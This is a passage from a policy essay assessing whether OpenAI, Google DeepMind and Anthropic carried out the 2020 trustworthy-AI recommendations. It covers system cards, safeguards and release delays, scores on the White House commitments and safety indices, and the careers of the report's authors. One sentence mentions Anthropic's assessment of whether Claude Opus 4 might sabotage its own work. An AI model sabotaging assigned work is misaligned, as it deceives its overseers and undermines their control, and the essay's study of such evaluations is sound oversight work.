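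OpenAI said it didn't publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because it wasn't a frontier model. That is a defensible reading of the 2023 paper, which is about models at or near the frontier, but it lets the developer decide which models need a report. OpenAI has since published system cards for less ambitious models too, such as GPT-5.5 Instant.

Anthropic has the best record of the three. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had 122 pages, including 36 on frontier risks and 29 on alignment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Only about two pages covered evaluations by outsiders. Anthropic published its fuller argument about whether Opus 4 might sabotage its work five months after releasing the model. Anthropic (2025) called that report a pilot and said its policy did not yet require one because the model had not crossed the relevant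 threshold.

### Have test results changed a release?

Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluations to affect what labs did, so whether a bad result has ever led a lab to stop or change anything matters more than the length and timing of reports.

Evaluation results have clearly changed the safeguards on some models. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. It released the model on schedule, but with stricter security and new filters. OpenAI took similar precautions against biological risks with ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies acted because they couldn't show that their models were safe, though they hadn't established that the models were dangerous.

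Delays are rarer and harder to interpret. In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, saying the company needed time for more safety tests. OpenAI was still waiting for the results, so the delay was not a response to them. Google released Argon after "months of delays", according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), but the report linked the launch to competition and a change of leadership, not to safety tests.

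The best examples come from 2026, when Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking skills and later paused general releases because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough. Google's two-week restriction on Carbon probably belongs with these, since Carbon also had strong hacking skills and Google said it was still improving the guardrails. But Google didn't identify a test result that prompted the restriction, and restricting the model for two weeks did the company little harm.

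There may have been more delays than the public knows about. A lab that finds and fixes a problem during training may never disclose it, and the authors saw risks in publishing such results.

Any effect on training, which the paper called the first line of defence, is harder to find. No lab is publicly known to have stopped a training run because of a dangerous capability or alignment result. Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run comes closest, but the company delayed it to improve security and alignment in general. At the end of 2025 all three labs' policies still contained conditions for halting development, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records, but by July 2026 all three had weakened their pledges to pause alone. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had said they could support a pause, but according to the Future of Life Institute,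 every such proposal depended on companies in several countries stopping at the same time. Shevlane and colleagues thought a developer should be ready to pause because of what it found in its own model, and they did not make this conditional on other companies pausing too.

Google DeepMind carried out the paper's recommendations to invest in research and write internal policies, though it applied those policies poorly to reporting in the spring of 2025. It at least partly carried out the recommendation to support outside work. Outsiders tested its models, but the public often couldn't tell who they were or how much access they had. There is too little evidence to judge its work with policymakers. OpenAI and Anthropic also carried out the recommendations on research and internal policies, and Anthropic reported its results more promptly than OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

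## Whether coauthorship made a difference

OpenAI and Google at least partly carried out most of the 2020 recommendations addressed to AI developers. It is tempting to conclude that labs follow advice more readily when their own staff help to write it. For that to be right, three separate claims would have to be true:

- The lab did what the paper advised.
- It did so because of the paper.
- It did more than comparable labs whose staff signed neither report.

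A verdict of "carried out" supports only the claim that the lab did what the paper advised.

### What evidence of influence would look like

Timing is the easiest test, because a paper can't have caused something that came before it. For example, Google's TensorFlow Federated and the method behind OpenAI's compute estimate for GPT-3 both predate the 2020 report.

If a lab's document cites the paper, somebody there had probably read it. If a coauthor also ran the work in question, that person could easily have brought the idea to the lab. But neither fact shows what the lab would have done otherwise. Finding out would require comparing labs that had coauthors on the paper with similar labs that didn't, preferably using records from before and after April 2020. No such study is known.

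The best evidence of influence is for OpenAI's external red teaming, which began in 2022, two years after the report and more than a year before the White House asked for anything similar. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* copied the 2020 report's definition of red teaming. Brundage, the lead author of the 2020 report, wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that teams he had led started the external red teaming programme and drove the company's first several system cards.

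Even here, coauthoring the report may have made little difference. Brundage had recommended red teaming in 2018, before joining OpenAI, and would probably have pushed for it there even if he had published nothing more. His convictions could explain both the report and the programme. If so, OpenAI deserves credit for hiring people with these views and letting them act on them.

The evidence that coauthorship made a difference is much weaker for safety bounties. OpenAI's first known contest opened in July 2025, more than five years after the report and about nine months after Brundage left.

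### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. Their study is the closest existing one to the comparison we need.

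The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports didn't count. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, making 480 decisions each. They agreed on about 76% of these, and the whole team discussed the rest.

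OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The average was 53%. Two patterns stood out:

- **Early signing.** The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues doubted that the extra two months explained this, since both groups had more than 15 months to act. They suspected that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better.
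- **Membership of the Frontier Model Forum.** The six members of this industry group took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum has published technical reports intended partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments.

OpenAI and Google were early signatories and founding members of the Forum. They were also the only two of the 16 companies whose staff coauthored the 2020 report, so the study can't separate the effect of coauthorship from whatever else they had in common.

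We can learn a little more by comparing OpenAI and Google with Anthropic and Microsoft, the Forum's other two founders, which also signed in July 2023. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Google 23, while Anthropic met 24 and Microsoft 22. The averages for the two pairs differ by only one indicator, which means very little because the scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. Anthropic is also hard to use as a comparison because people who cowrote the earlier reports helped found it.

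Nine of the indicators cover subjects close to the 2020 recommendations, namely red teaming, information sharing and rewards for reporting flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic met all nine. Google, Microsoft and Meta met six each, so on these subjects Google did no better than Microsoft and Meta, whose staff had coauthored none of the papers.

The commitments also differ from the recommendations in ways that affect the scores. OpenAI got full marks for rewarding reports of flaws based on evidence from before 2025, when it had not yet held its first known contest for safety flaws. The White House list has no equivalent of the recommendations on compute or audit trails, and includes promises that are not among the ten recommendations, such as watermarking AI-generated images. Many companies got the watermarking points only because they didn't make models that produce images or sound.

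The study measures what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could have kept the others without publishing any evidence. But a company with a large communications department may have looked better than it was. Intel and xAI did not sign the commitments, so the study has no scores for them.

### OpenAI's account of its own record

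In February 2025 OpenAI published an update on its voluntary commitments, organised around promises made at international summits in Bletchley and Seoul, not the White House list. The subjects overlap a lot. The company cited its Preparedness Framework, its Red Teaming Network, system cards for six products and testing by the American and British AI safety institutes.

OpenAI described its record more favourably than Wang and colleagues did in their study, even though they ranked the company first. OpenAI wrote that its system cards covered "limitations in performance that have implications for the domains of appropriate use", a phrase that also appears in the White House text, but Wang and colleagues gave it no point for reporting limitations or appropriate uses. OpenAI also mentioned investing in safeguards against insider threats, but they gave it no point for that either.

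Both could be right about insider threats, because a company may have good defences and sensibly keep the details private. The disagreement over system cards is harder to explain that way, since anyone can read them. It is probably about how specific a description of a model's limits has to be. These disagreements show why a company's own statement that it kept a promise is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its commitments to specific actions. A similar page for the 2020 recommendations would make it much easier to judge what any lab had done about them.

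In its update, OpenAI presented its safety work as fulfilling promises to governments and did not mention the 2020 report. This is only modest evidence that the report didn't influence that work, because OpenAI published the update just before a summit in Paris and had an obvious reason to stress the promises it had made at earlier summits.

### Comparison with Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Two other sets of ratings allow a wider comparison. For the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a company survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards, weighting the indicators as they chose, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

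*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. It assessed only what the policies contained, not whether companies followed them.

| Company | Staff on the 2018 or 2020 report? | White House commitments (to end of 2024) | Safety policy (2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) |
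| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Both | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 2020 | 77% | 20% | C |
| Anthropic | Founded later, partly by authors | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Microsoft | No | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | No | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | No | Not a signatory | 16% | F |

OpenAI does well in every column, and xAI does badly in both columns where it appears. Google fits the pattern less well. Stelling and colleagues put Google DeepMind slightly below Meta because Meta's policy had more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases that left the company free to decide later. The safety index ranks Google DeepMind above Meta, partly because it also counts research and testing.

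Coauthorship is also a poor explanation for changes in rank. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Neither company had signed the reports, so something else must have changed their rankings.

IBM is another counterexample. None of its staff coauthored either report, yet Wan and colleagues gave it 95 out of 100 in their 2025 transparency index, the highest score in the index's history.

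The grades in the AI Safety Index need some caution because they come from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI and lists the index on its home page alongside projects such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could be careful and still reject that proposal. But these are two of ten indicators in one of six areas. If the experts gave equal weight to each area and to each indicator within it, these two would make up only about 3% of the overall grade.

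Two of the seven experts, Tegan Maharaj and David Krueger, coauthored the 2020 report, so they may give more credit than others would for the practices it recommended. They have no obvious reason to favour the companies that employed their coauthors. More seriously for this comparison, the institute drew on SaferAI's criteria and evidence when it assessed safety policies, so the two sets of ratings are not fully independent.

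### Other reasons labs acted

Public pressure explains some of the timing well. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro eight days after Fortune reported that the card was missing, and its next flagship had a card on the day of release. Google may have been about to publish the first card anyway, but the bad press is a more likely cause than a five-year-old report.

Government requests probably mattered more from 2023 on. When Anthropic announced its 2024 bounty for jailbreaks, it cited its commitments to the White House and the G7. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If the labs comply, that requirement would be enough to explain why, without any influence from the 2020 report.

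**Law** can't explain much of what labs had done by the end of 2025, because California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, though some companies may have prepared early. It will explain more from now on. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to make them vaguer.

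**Commercial value** would explain the pattern of bounties. OpenAI's rewards for security bugs, which can drive customers away, have been much larger than its rewards for unsafe behaviour by its models. Audits may have commercial value too. Brundage and colleagues argued in 2026 that audits could help a lab win government and business customers and get insurance more easily. But if labs had found this argument convincing, they would presumably have started audits earlier.

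Whether a company develops leading general-purpose models seems to matter more than its size, because journalists and governments watch the developers of those models most closely. Most of the high scorers are rich, and rich companies can afford red teams, but Apple came last in the White House study and Nvidia got only 50%.

### Why labs left some recommendations undone

The simplest explanation is that the authors had no power to bind their employers. An ordinary employee could hardly expect to commit OpenAI to anything by signing a report, when even a board member had limited protection if she published criticism. According to Fortune (2024), Sam Altman had "laid into" Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, because she coauthored a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. That paper was not one of the two earlier reports, but Toner had coauthored both of those as well.

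At least six of the ten people who signed the 2020 report as OpenAI employees had left by January 2026: Brundage, Clark, Askell, Barnes, O'Keefe and Sastry. The timing of their departures doesn't explain OpenAI's failures very well. OpenAI stopped disclosing training compute in March 2023, while Brundage still led policy work there. After he left, it continued red teaming and started its safety bounties.

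Competition is a better explanation for the secrecy about compute, and OpenAI gave it as a reason at the time. It also helps explain why labs have weakened some of their promises. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety policies, quotes Anthropic's statement that its revised policy aimed for unilateral commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". Anthropic still described the risks it thought the whole industry should address together.

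The mechanisms that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020 were meant to relieve competitive pressure between labs, but that pressure also made the mechanisms harder to carry out. A lab that adopts them alone has to take on the burden and reveal information before it can see what its rivals are doing.

Cost and secrecy explain only some of the labs' failures to carry out recommendations. A thorough audit takes up staff time and exposes trade secrets, and both burdens grow as the auditor looks deeper. But Twitter ran a bias bounty in 2021, and a small one wouldn't have cost OpenAI or Google much or required them to reveal how they built their models. The most likely reason they didn't try one is that nobody with enough influence, inside or outside either company, cared enough about it.

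### What happened to the authors

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, most recently as senior adviser on its readiness for artificial general intelligence. Brundage gave three related reasons:

1. He had too little time for research he considered important, and OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much".
2. He wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas that came from the industry.
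3. He had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI, and had already told its executives and board what he thought was missing.

He thought some limits on publication were reasonable, had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own rules, and still encouraged most people to work there. But he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI moved the members of his team to other parts of the company.

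Brundage went on to head AVERI. In a *Scaling Laws* interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed using insurers, investors and government buyers to push companies towards audits. This is a change from 2020, when Brundage worked at an AI developer and was trying to persuade developers from the inside.

Other authors took similar ideas to different places. Beth Barnes's METR and Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's Anthropic are the most prominent examples, but at least four more authors moved to labs or evaluators:

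- Charlotte Stix, a 2020 author, is now at Apollo Research.
- David Krueger was a founding research director at the UK's AI Security Institute.
- Sebastian Farquhar, a 2018 author at Oxford, had moved to Google DeepMind by 2023 and was second author of its paper on model evaluation.
- Jade Leung, a 2020 author at Oxford, had moved to OpenAI by 2023 and coauthored the same paper.

The coauthors' careers make it hard to find a clean comparison group. Anthropic signed neither report, but one coauthor runs it and another helped found it, so it is hardly free of the reports' influence. If Anthropic carried out the recommendations as well as OpenAI did, coauthorship may have made no difference, or the coauthors may have brought their habits to Anthropic. The second explanation seems more plausible for red teaming, since three of them worked on Anthropic's 2022 paper about it.

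### Influence through norms and laws

The strongest case for the reports is that they changed what other people expected of labs. Besides appealing to developers' goodwill, Brundage and colleagues meant their 2020 report to increase "the specificity and diversity of demands" that users, policymakers and civil society could make of developers. A legislator who wants safer AI but doesn't know what to ask for can use the report's list of ten mechanisms.

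Several of those demands have since appeared in commitments and laws. The White House commitments included red teaming, information sharing and rewards for reporting unsafe behaviour. California and New York passed laws on confidential incident reporting, and Illinois will require independent audits. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills now before Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and provide the power to block dangerous ones. On this view, it matters little whether OpenAI acted in 2020, because the report helped to define good practice that governments later began to require.

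Brundage and colleagues similarly argued in 2026 that early norms can shape what formal regulation can realistically demand later. It is easier to require a practice by law once a few companies have shown that it is possible. OpenAI's early red teaming may have been useful in this way even if the company would have done it without the report.

The ideas had other sources, which weakens this case. Brundage and colleagues borrowed red teaming and bounties from computer security, and incident databases had a well-known model in aviation. Officials could have borrowed the ideas directly from those fields. The companies may also have influenced the government, since the White House negotiated with labs that were already doing some of what it asked. That would fit the finding that the earliest signatories scored best.

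The authors probably had some influence on later norms, because several of them helped to run the organisations that now test and audit AI. It is much less clear whether the reports themselves influenced those norms. Records of how officials drafted the 2023 commitments and the state laws would help to settle the question, particularly if they showed who advised the drafters and which papers the drafters read.
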